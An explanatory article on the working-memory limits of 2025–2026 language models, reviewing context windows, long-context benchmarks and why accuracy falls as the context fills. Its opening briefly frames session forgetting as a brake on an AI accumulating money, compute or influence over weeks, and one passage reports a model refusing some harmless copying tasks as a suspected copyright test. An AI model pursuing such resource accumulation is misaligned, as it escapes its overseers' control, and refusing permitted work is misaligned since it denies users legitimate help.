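# Working memory limits of 2025 AI models: long-context degradation and recall across sessions

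## What is a model's working memory, and what is lost when a session ends?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and produces more text one small piece at a time. Its working memory is the text it can take into account while producing the next piece, and this memory has a fixed maximum size. The models of 2025 used their working memory less reliably as it filled up, and by default they kept none of it after a conversation or task ended. These limits matter for ordinary work, such as programming jobs that run for days, and for AI safety. An AI system trying to accumulate money, computing power or influence would have to keep a project going for weeks, and it might not manage that if it forgot everything every few hours.

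### Weights and context

A model holds information in two places. One is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights hold general knowledge, such as grammar, French history and the conventions of a programming language. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights and serves the same ones to every user, which is why models have a knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026, and its weights hold little or nothing about later events.

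The other place is the context, the text in front of the model right now: instructions, documents, the conversation so far and whatever the model has already written in reply. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. *Context windows*, a developer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, calls the window a "working memory" and contrasts it with the text the model learned from in training. Developers measure the window in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token and a rare word splits into several, so a token averages about three quarters of an English word.

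Even within one conversation, the model does not carry anything forward by itself. Each time the user sends a message, the software sends the model the entire conversation again. In mid-2026, however, Anthropic's interface removed Claude's earlier reasoning passages when a new user message arrived, so the context kept the conclusions without much of the reasoning behind them. If the text outgrows the window, generation stops unless the software makes room by dropping the oldest messages or replacing them with a summary (compaction).

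A session is one continuous run of a model on one context, and it ends when the software discards that context. Suppose an engineer has a payroll program that fails at the end of some months. On Monday, a model reads the code, tries two fixes that don't work, and then discovers that one function gives February thirty days. It corrects the function, and the session ends. On Tuesday, the engineer opens a new session and types, "The payroll bug is back. What did we find yesterday?" The new context holds only that message and any standing instructions the product adds. The model's weights haven't changed since Monday morning. The model can list common causes of payroll bugs and might guess February, but it has no record of what it tried or found on Monday.

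If the engineer pastes in Monday's transcript, the model can answer at once. A one-line note about February would work nearly as well for this question, but it wouldn't help the model identify which fixes had already failed, because the note doesn't list them.

If the engineer reopens Monday's conversation instead of starting a new one, the software sends the saved text to the model again, so the session effectively continues. A developer may also later train a new model on old transcripts, which would move some of their content into the weights, but this is slow and the engineer has no control over what the new model retains. Continual learning would address the problem more directly. It means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, usually through changes to the weights, and the standard chat models of 2025 did not do it.

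### Attention, and why long inputs cost more

Models relate the parts of a context to each other through an operation called attention. Before it produces a token, the model scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current position. It turns the scores into shares that add up to one, then draws information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their shares. For example, a lease might name the tenant as Ms Okafor on page 3 and break off on page 90 at "the deposit goes back to Ms". If attention works well, the name on page 3 gets a large share, and the model can copy it directly, without relaying it through the 86 pages in between.

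This direct access takes a lot of computation. In the traditional design, each token attends to all the tokens before it, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. A text of 200,000 tokens contains about 20 billion pairs of tokens and a text of 1 million contains about 500 billion, so five times the text requires 25 times the comparisons. Many developers have therefore limited full attention to some layers. The open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use it in only one layer out of four, and other models restrict some layers to a sliding window of nearby tokens.

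Epoch AI tested for the effect by timing how long several models took to begin answering prompts of roughly 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. According to the fitted curves, another 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds to the wait for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a context of 100,000 tokens, and 0.32 seconds at 1 million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, it added 0.13 seconds at both lengths. Epoch AI infers that full attention plays a much smaller part in the Claude models. The inference is indirect because the timings include network and queueing delays, but three statistical treatments of those delays led to the same conclusion.

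The cost of a long context adds up faster than the delay, especially for agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools and reading the results, and each turn sends the whole context again. Providers reduce the cost by caching the processed form of text the model has already read and charging less to reuse it, typically a tenth of the normal input price. Even so, in a worked example from Epoch AI, a request to Claude Opus 5 with 1,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 8 cents with a cached context of 100,000 tokens and about 48 cents with one of 900,000.

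The difference adds up over a whole run. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens at each step fills a 1-million-token window in 500 steps and re-reads about 250 million tokens, which costs roughly $125 at Epoch AI's cached price. Splitting the same 500 steps into five runs that each fill 200,000 tokens cuts the re-reading cost to about $25. Keeping contexts short therefore saves money even when a model accepts long ones. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex by default compacts its context before it reaches 272,000 tokens, although the GPT-5.6 models behind it accept 1.05 million. OpenAI also doubles its input price above 272,000 input tokens.

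### How much fits

The advertised window is the context length a developer states for a model. In 2025 it could vary by customer. Claude Sonnet 4 launched with a window of 200,000 tokens, and in August Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) announced an increase to 1 million, enough for more than 75,000 lines of code. The larger window was in public beta, at first only for customers in a high spending tier or with custom limits, and input tokens cost twice as much for prompts above 200,000 tokens.

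The figures for the other 2025 models in the table below come from the programmer Simon Willison's *20 posts tagged “long-context”* and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. The November 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *Models overview* and two third-party summaries, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026).

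| Model | Date | Advertised window in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 200,000; 1 million in beta from August | Anthropic |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,047,576 (input) | Willison |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million (claimed) | Willison |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | about 1 million | Willison |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 400,000 | eWeek |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1 million | Anthropic |
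| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 input | TrustList |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 1 million | TecAdmin |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 1 million | TecAdmin |

The largest context windows have barely grown since early 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already accepted 1,048,576 tokens then, by Willison's account, and the flagship models of late 2026 accept about the same number. Long context has, however, become cheaper and more widely available. Anthropic dropped its surcharge for long prompts on two models in March 2026, and by November even its small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 5.5, accepted a million tokens. Some smaller companies are trying to compete on length. Dotson (2026) reported one such launch in December, in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*.

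### In pages and hours

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a reference page from September 2026, equates 200,000 tokens with about 150,000 words, and the company's help pages equate the same number of tokens with about 500 pages or more. However, since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's models have split text into smaller pieces, so 1 million tokens now hold about 555,000 words instead of 750,000. A current Claude model with a million-token window therefore takes in about a quarter less English than Claude Sonnet 4 did in its beta.

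There is no standard rate for converting hours of agent work to tokens, so the figures below assume that each step adds 2,000 tokens, as in Epoch AI's pricing example, and takes one minute.

| | 200,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pages, Claude models of 2025 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Pages, current Claude models | 370 | 1,850 |
| Agent steps | 100 | 500 |
| Hours of agent work | 1.7 | 8.3 |

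On these assumptions, an agent would fill a million-token window in about one working day, though this depends on the kind of work. An agent that reads large files and takes in 10,000 tokens a step would fill the window in under two hours, while one that mostly waits for long computations could stay within it for days. At the assumed pace, a week of round-the-clock work produces about 20 million tokens, which is twenty times that window and twice the one Meta claimed for Llama 4 Scout. A project of several weeks would have to span many contexts, connected by notes or summaries.

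### The comparison with human memory

In psychology, working memory is the small store in which a person keeps a phone number while dialling it, or a carried digit in mental arithmetic. A context window is similar up to a point. Both hold material for the current task separately from long-term knowledge, and both work worse when they also hold irrelevant material.

The comparison with human working memory understates how much a context window can hold. A person can keep only a few unrelated items in mind, and loses them within seconds without rehearsing them. A context window holds hundreds or thousands of pages word for word, though the model may not use all of that text.

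Comparing a model's context to human working memory makes the model seem better at learning than it is. What passes through a person's working memory can leave lasting traces, so an engineer who spends Monday on a payroll bug remembers it on Tuesday without notes and will probably recognize a similar bug sooner. A standard model transfers nothing from its context into its weights. Its context has to serve as both working memory and a record of the day's events, and both are lost when the session ends. A closer comparison is a specialist who can't form new lasting memories and works at an enormous desk that is cleared every night. Unlike the contents of that desk, however, a model's context can be copied exactly into a thousand other sessions.

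### Three questions about memory

The advertised size of a model's context window indicates only how much information fits in it, not how well the model uses that information or what remains after the session ends. Claims about AI memory often conflate the three.

Tests can measure a model's effective context length, the length up to which it stays above a stated accuracy on a stated task. This can be much shorter than the context window. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. In January 2025, Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, complained in a remark quoted by Willison that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. This is one practitioner's impression from coding with the models of the time, but those lengths are a small fraction of what the models could accept.

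The size of a model's context window does not affect what survives a session. When the software discarded the context, Claude Sonnet 4, with a window of 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1, with a million, both lost everything except what a person or the model itself had saved in external memory, such as a file or database that a later session could read. A larger window would only have made room for more of an earlier session's transcript, if someone had saved it. Product announcements can blur this difference. In the title *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026), "memory" could mean a larger context window, which holds more within a session, or a larger external store, which keeps more between sessions.

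## How much accuracy do models lose as the context fills?

Researchers measure this loss by giving a model the same kind of task at several input lengths and comparing the scores. The loss depends heavily on the task. In 2025, a leading model could find one out-of-place sentence in a very long text almost every time, but it answered simple questions about a 113,000-token chat history clearly worse than when given only the few relevant lines.

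### The needle test

The first widely used measure was the needle test, also called needle in a haystack. A tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. For example, the needle might be "The locker code at the Lisbon office is 4471" and the question "What is the locker code at the Lisbon office?" The developer Gregory Kamradt published the best-known version in 2023, using essays by the investor Paul Graham as the surrounding text. By 2024, almost all leading models answered such questions nearly perfectly at 128,000 tokens, which made the problem of long inputs seem largely solved.

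The test is easy because the question repeats most of the needle. A model only has to find where "locker", "code" and "Lisbon" occur together, which a keyword search could also do. Karpinska, Thai, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, also objected that the needle is easier to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and that it holds only a sentence of evidence. Real questions are often harder. A tenant who asks whether a lease allows subletting may need a clause that uses only the word "assign", a definition forty pages earlier and an amendment at the end.

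### Questions that share no words with the answer

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2025) kept the needle test but removed the word overlap between the question and the needle. In one example, the question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?" and the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To connect the two, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki.

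NoLiMa tested 12 leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, all with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on texts of less than 1,000 tokens, but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised window. At that length, ten of the 12 models scored less than half of their short-text scores.

Modarressi and colleagues define a model's effective context length as the longest input at which it keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. GPT-4o's effective length was 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of its advertised window.

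NoLiMa tests knowledge and search together, since 72.4% of its question pairs require outside knowledge. That requirement can't explain the fall in scores, because GPT-4o evidently had the necessary facts at 1,000 tokens and the questions were the same at 32,000. But a wrong answer could mean either that the model missed the sentence about Yuki or that it found the sentence and failed to connect it with Helsinki. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa's texts, at lengths of up to 1 million characters, and requires models to cite the needle they used, which helps to distinguish the two failures.

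Small models still show the effect strongly. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) reports tests of two small open models that Alibaba released in 2024 and 2025. On NoLiMa, the newer one, Qwen3-4B, fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering task, it fell only from 85.2% to 75.4% over the same range. The paper's proposed correction raised the older model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 17.2% to 29.1% on NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens, but the corrected model's score still halved between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

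### Chroma's tests of the 2025 models

Chroma's July 2025 technical report, *Context Rot*, covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Qwen3. Its title became a common name for the fall in reliability as the input grows. Anthropic used the term in a February 2026 product announcement to describe a frequent complaint about AI models.

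Most long-context tests get harder as they get longer, because a longer document usually requires more reasoning. Chroma avoided this in its needle experiments by keeping the question and the needle the same and changing only the amount of other text. The team tested each combination of needle and surrounding text at eight input lengths, with the needle in 11 positions. The whole study took 194,480 model calls. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, after the team had checked its grading against human judgments.

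The first experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question. The team wrote eight needles for each of two questions, some close to a restatement and others much vaguer. They measured the resemblance with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On short inputs, the better models answered correctly even with the vaguest needles. As the input grew, accuracy fell for all the needles, but faster for the vague ones. The needle's position made no notable difference in this experiment.

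The next experiment added distractors, passages that resemble the needed fact but don't answer the question. The question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the answer was to write every week. The four distractors gave the best advice from a college professor, the worst advice from the college classmate, the best advice from a high school classmate, and advice from the college classmate that the writer no longer considered the best. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. The drop grew with the length of the input, and some distractors lowered accuracy more than others.

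When they failed, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often said they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Both count as errors in the scores, but a user would notice a missing answer at once and might act on a wrong one.

Chroma also tested whether a needle is harder to find when its subject matches the surrounding text. In Paul Graham's essays, models found needles about information retrieval more easily than needles about writing. In research papers, the needle's subject made almost no difference.

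Shuffling the text had a clearer effect. Models did better in every configuration when the sentences around the needle were in random order. The team had expected shuffling to make the needle harder to find, since it would no longer interrupt a logical argument, and they gave no firm explanation for the result. It suggests that tests which pad the input with disconnected filler underestimate the loss on ordinary documents, which are coherent.

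### Three hundred tokens against 113,000

In the experiment closest to everyday use, Chroma used 306 questions from LongMemEval, a test of how well chat assistants remember past conversations. Models received each question once with the full chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Given the full history, which contained both dates, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not provide them.

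Every model did better on the short version. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer when they were unsure. Reasoning modes, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raised scores on both versions but did not eliminate the gap.

The long version adds a search step and sometimes contains distractors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. That matters little for users, since real chat histories have the same features. The short version is also a best case, because its 300 tokens came from passages the test had already labeled as relevant, plus manual corrections. A real product would have to find the relevant passages before sending only those to a model, and it would sometimes miss one.

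### Copying a list of words

In the last experiment, models had to copy a text that repeated one word, such as "apple", except for a single odd word, such as "apples". The texts ran from 25 to 10,000 words, and the odd word's position varied widely. The score depended on how many single-character changes were needed to turn the copy into the original.

When models had to copy a sequence of one repeated word with a single different word in it, accuracy fell for every model as the sequence grew, although 10,000 of these words take up at most a few tens of thousands of tokens. Models wrote the repeated word until they reached their output limit, stopped too early or put the different word in the wrong place. Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce text that was not in the input at around 500 to 750 words. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B wrote repeatedly that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Claude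 Opus 4 refused 2.89% of the attempts, in some cases citing a suspected test of whether it would reproduce copyrighted material.

A longer sequence also requires a longer answer, so this experiment measures difficulties with writing as well as reading. This makes it relevant to agents, whose own output makes up much of their context.

### How far to trust Chroma

Chroma sells retrieval software, which stores a company's documents and gives a model only the passages that seem relevant to a question. A finding that models do worse with long inputs helps sell such software. The page presenting the study also invites readers to apply for jobs improving retrieval.

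Several things support Chroma's study. Chroma published the code for its experiments, so sceptics can rerun them. It also reported results that don't help its case, such as the absence of a position effect and the mixed findings on subject matter. NoLiMa, which Adobe's research arm hosts, had already shown steep losses with a different set of questions. An October 2025 paper is titled *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. The most persuasive support is Anthropic's warning to developers about long contexts, because the company earns more when customers send longer inputs.

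The finding that 2025 models generally lose accuracy as the context fills is therefore well supported. The size of the loss is less certain because it varied with the model, the wording of the question and the surrounding text.

### Eight nearly identical needles

Once the needle test had become too easy, developers turned to a harder one called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). Google introduced it in 2024, and OpenAI published its own version in 2025. The test is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for pieces of writing, such as a poem about otters, an essay about otters, or a poem about trains. Some requests repeat, so after hundreds of turns the conversation might contain eight otter poems. The final message asks the model to repeat a particular one, such as the fifth.

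A search for "otter" would turn up all eight poems and several essays, so the model also has to keep track of the poems' order. The other seven poems are very close distractors. A model that found all eight and chose one at random would pick the right poem an eighth of the time.

Scores depend on both the number of needles and the length of the conversation. GPT-5 scored 95.2% in 2025 with two needles at 128,000 tokens, according to LLM Stats' leaderboard page *OpenAI-MRCR*. The figures below are from the second edition of the test, MRCR v2, in a much harder version with eight needles and up to about 1 million tokens. Anthropic and OpenAI published four of these figures for their own models. The others are second-hand, from software vendor CodingFleet's blog post *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and AnotherWrapper's comparison page *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m*.

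| Model | Available by | Input tokens | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 1 million | 18.5% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 million | 76% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
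| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 98.1% | AnotherWrapper |

In about a year, the best reported score rose from near chance to nearly perfect. That improvement is far too large to be explained by differences in test settings, but smaller differences between rows may mean little. OpenAI groups all conversations between 512,000 and 1 million tokens, so its average input is shorter than in a test run at the full million. It also reports the highest score at any level of reasoning effort, which may be better than what a customer gets at the default setting. Published figures vary even for the same model. In March 2026, Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available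 for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* gave Opus 4.6 a score of 78.3%, about two points higher than the company's earlier figure.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored an odd 32.2%, less than half the score of the model it replaced. The newer model may be worse at this task, or the two tests may have used different settings. Opus 4.7 also splits text into smaller pieces, so the longest test conversations might no longer fit in its context window. Unless both models are tested under the same settings, the score is weak evidence of a decline.

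GPT-5.6 Sol still lost accuracy as the context grew, scoring 91.5% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 73.8% above 512,000. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in the shorter range and more than 96% in the longer one. On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, Willison, who had not yet tried it, commented that OpenAI might have overcome one of the persistent problems with long contexts. However, the scores of both leading models have not been independently replicated, and OpenAI's table gives no scores for competing models.

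### From finding a passage to using the whole text

A model that scores 96% on MRCR can find one passage and count similar ones, but many tasks require more. For example, an auditor checking whether any of 400 invoices was paid twice has to compare the invoices with each other, because no single passage contains the answer.

Graphwalks, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to this kind of work. The input is a long list of one-way connections between points with meaningless names. In one version, the model starts at a given point and works outwards, step by step, to find the points it can reach. In another, it lists every point with a connection leading to a given one. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.4% on the first version at 1 million tokens, which the company described in March 2026 as the highest result among leading models at that length. Newsletter writer Doroshenko,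 who gives the 74.0% on MRCR for GPT-5.5, also reports that it scored 58.5% on the second version of Graphwalks above 128,000 tokens.

Graphwalks can't show how much of the difficulty comes from length alone. As Chroma points out, a longer input also means a larger network, which makes the task itself harder.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) holds the input length at about 128,000 tokens and varies other factors. The model receives a list of roughly 26,000 random strings of letters. In the basic task, it has to find five neighbouring strings that are in alphabetical order. If the strings were ordinary words, a correct answer would be "amber, cedar, fern, moss, violet".

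A harder version adds eight near-misses to the list, each with two neighbouring words swapped, such as "amber, fern, cedar, moss, violet". Jain and Velingker either scattered the near-misses through the list or placed them together with the correct sequence. In another version, the model must find the longest alphabetical sequence in the list, which requires comparing candidates. The table gives the results with high reasoning effort.

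| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five strings in order | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| The same, with scattered near-misses | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| The same, with near-misses next to the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Find the longest sequence in order | 23% | 12% | 2% |

The second and third rows have the same input length and the same number of near-misses, so the difference in results must come from where the near-misses are. Claude Opus 4.6 could tell the correct sequence from the near-misses when they were close together, but almost never when they were tens of thousands of tokens apart. When the models gave a wrong answer, even its first string was wrong, so they had failed to locate the sequence rather than miscopying it.

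Part of the collapse came from a limit on answer length. Jain and Velingker capped each answer, including the reasoning, at 16,000 tokens, and reaching this limit was the main cause of failure. Raising it to 128,000 tokens increased GPT-5.4's score on the basic task from 62% to 92%. But at every limit they tried, GPT-5.4 did substantially worse on the harder versions than on the basic task. Its score also fell from 92% to 10%, even with the higher limit, when they used shorter strings so that a 128,000-token input held 60,000 strings instead of 26,000. The number of items a model has to check can therefore matter as much as the number of tokens.

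Accuracy also fell less on real documents. In texts of up to 365,000 tokens, scattered near-misses lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4 scored 36% with them. A short computer program could solve all these tasks instantly, and an agent with a programming tool could write one. The scores apply to models that must do the tasks by reading, which is necessary when comparing arguments or promises instead of strings of letters.

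### Questions about business documents

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) used tasks closer to office work. Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, stored invented facts in a database and used a program to generate documents from them with templates, so the correct answer to every question was known in advance. Some questions are about a single document. Others require the model to count, add up or compare facts from several documents. A third group is about people or things that appear in none of the documents, so any specific answer is a fabrication.

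The study tested 26 of its 35 models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Their accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. GLM 4.7 lost 3.2 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, improved, and it answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly at either length. The study also tested 11 models at 200,000 tokens, where they scored 23.9 points lower on average than at 32,000.

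Accuracy fell gradually in some models and sharply in others. Qwen3 Next 80B scored 93.9%, 87.9% and 82.7% at the three lengths. GLM 4.6 scored 93.3% and 85.8% at the first two, then fell to 37.7% at 200,000 tokens, where it invented answers to 72% of the questions about things that didn't exist. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta advertised with a 10-million-token window, scored 68.3% at 32,000 tokens and 46.1% at 200,000.

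A model's effective context length depends on the accuracy a user requires. For example, the longest of the three lengths at which Qwen3 Next 80B reaches 90% accuracy on these questions is 32,000 tokens. For 85% accuracy it is 128,000, and for 80% it is 200,000.

Models lost more accuracy at combining facts than at finding them. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 92.9% to 81.7% on questions about single documents and from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions that draw on several. Length explains only part of the larger drop, because longer inputs also contained more documents to combine. The model still lost 11 points on single-document questions, which don't require combining documents.

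Roig's study tested only models with openly available weights, most of them from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't cover the leading commercial models. The results are also favourable to the tested models, because Roig reported the best result at each length across several temperature settings, which control how randomly a model chooses words.

### Which losses remain

The strongest models of late 2026 have largely overcome the accuracy loss that MRCR measures. According to their developers' figures, they can pick out one passage among close imitations at nearly any length that fits in their windows. Cheaper models lag behind. GPT-5.6 Luna costs about a seventeenth as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, and AnotherWrapper lists it at 41.3% on the 8-needle test near 1 million tokens, against 73.8% for Sol. A product that uses a small model on long documents to save money may still have much of the problem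 that users had in 2025.

It is much less clear whether the newest models can also combine facts from across a long text. MRCR was the only long-context test in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra. The weak results on tasks that need the whole text come from older models (from early 2026 in Jain and Velingker's tests), so they don't show that Astra would fail in the same way. Jain and Velingker's results also give some reason to expect improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 found the five ordered strings in 97% of cases with high reasoning effort and 25% without reasoning, which suggests that models lose less accuracy when they can spend more computation checking what they read. This checking makes every long task slower and more expensive, and when near-misses were scattered through the text, Opus 4.6 scored only 1% even with high effort.

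## Why does accuracy fall when the information is still in the context?

Researchers have proposed that attention may spread too thinly over a long text, that models may give more weight to information near the beginning and end, and that training may include too few long texts. Some experiments also suggest that length itself lowers accuracy, even when a model can find everything it needs. These causes can act together. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models, because outsiders can't inspect the attention inside commercial ones.

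### Attention spread over too many tokens

A model turns its relevance scores into shares of attention with a function called softmax. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose that one token is relevant, that its score exceeds the others by a margin m, and that the other n − 1 tokens all have the same score. The common score cancels out, which leaves the relevant token with this share:

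share = e^m / (e^m + n − 1)

With a margin of 10, e^m is about 22,000, so the relevant token gets as much weight as 22,000 others combined. It therefore outweighs all the other tokens in a text of 1,000 tokens, but they outweigh it in a text of 1 million.

| Tokens in the context | Share with a margin of 10 | Margin needed for half the attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 11.5 |
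| 1 million | 0.02 | 13.8 |

According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a token keeps the same share of a head's attention only if its scoring margin over the other tokens grows with the logarithm of the context length. Each tenfold increase in length requires the margin to rise by 2.3. Ordinary training may not produce such margins when the relevant facts are scattered through a lot of filler. A proof in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) shows that beyond a certain length no token can receive nearly all of a head's attention, because the model's weights limit the margin.

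*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) analyses how distractors make the problem worse when they score nearly as high as the relevant token. In the 1,000-token example, four distractors with a margin of 9 would cut the relevant token's share of attention from 0.96 to 0.40. The same analysis implies that a written-out reasoning step can't pass on more of the needed fact than its own share of attention to that fact, so reasoning helps only if some step finds the fact first.

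Measurements in real models partly match the formula. *LaPA²* (2025) tracked how much attention models paid to a fixed opening passage while they wrote. The passage's share fell roughly in inverse proportion to the total length, as the formula predicts when all scores are similar. *FocuSFT* (2026) examined a 4,096-token sample of an agent's work and found that a model with standard fine-tuning put only 13.5% of its attention on the content of the context. Models tend to put much of their attention on "attention sinks", tokens at the beginning that absorb attention when nothing else is strongly relevant. A different training method raised the content's share to 41.4%, so training can reduce dilution.

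The formula describes a single attention head, the unit that computes these shares. A real model has dozens of layers, each with many heads running in parallel, and different heads can give large shares to different tokens. The irrelevant tokens also don't all have the same score.

A small share of attention doesn't always mean a weak signal. If the irrelevant tokens contribute almost no information, the relevant token still dominates what the head passes on. Many models then rescale the result to a standard size, which restores its strength. By this argument, from *Exposing Attention Glitches*, dilution may not affect a layer's output at all when few tokens carry competing information. However, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that each layer adds its output to a running total, so whatever an early layer found can become a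 smaller part of what later layers read.

Several proposed remedies follow from the formula. One multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the length, which widens the margins at the required rate. Another picks a shortlist of documents and ignores the rest. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers both for inputs of a million tokens. However, *AdaRoPE* (2026) presents evidence that one scaling factor for the whole model isn't enough, because different heads need different amounts of sharpening.

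If OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra are right, a model can find one passage among close imitations in nearly a million tokens despite dilution. Dilution makes long inputs harder, but how much harder depends on the model's design and training.

### The lost middle

The best-known account of long-context failure is that accuracy depends on where the information is in the context. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Models usually did best when it was at the very beginning or end and worst when it was in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when it received only the right passage and 56.1% when it received none. With the right passage in the middle of 20 or 30, it could do worse than with no passages.

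Part of the difficulty might come from reading order, because a standard language model processes each passage before it reaches a question at the end, so the question can't affect how it processes the passages. Liu and colleagues tested this by putting the question both before and after the material. When the task was to look up a random identifier in a list of 300, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo's long-window version rose from 45.6% at the worst position in the list to 100%. But repeating the question made little difference on the Wikipedia questions.

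*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) traces the U-shape to the basic design of these models, before any training. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. An untrained model spreads its attention evenly, so in a text of three tokens, A, B and C, the first layer turns C into an equal mixture of all three. The same layer also mixes A into B. When C draws on B in the second layer, it therefore gets more of A, and the mixture at C becomes 61% A, 28% B and 11% C.

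Models also have residual connections, which carry each token's content directly from one layer to the next. If half of each layer's output comes through them, the mixture at C after two layers is 32% A, 24% B and 44% C. The middle token has the least influence because the first token's content arrives by many indirect routes and the last token's content arrives by the direct route.

Chowdhury tested Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, on texts of 2,048 tokens and found this pattern before training and broadly the same pattern afterward. Chowdhury measured how strongly each position influences the output, not how accurately a model retrieves information from it, and does not claim that training can't overcome the bias.

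This design flaw doesn't determine accuracy by itself, because the U-shape often doesn't appear. Chroma found no notable effect of position in its needle test of 2025 models, although in its word-copying task, models placed the one different word most accurately when it came near the beginning. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with information near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. Earlier studies reviewed in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that position bias differs between models and changes with input length. In some practical document-search systems, this bias hardly matters because it affects misleading passages as well as useful ones.

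The effect has nevertheless reappeared in recent models. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among given options instead of writing an answer. Each question depended on one sentence in a text of 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. All three did worst when this sentence was near the middle of the text, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%.

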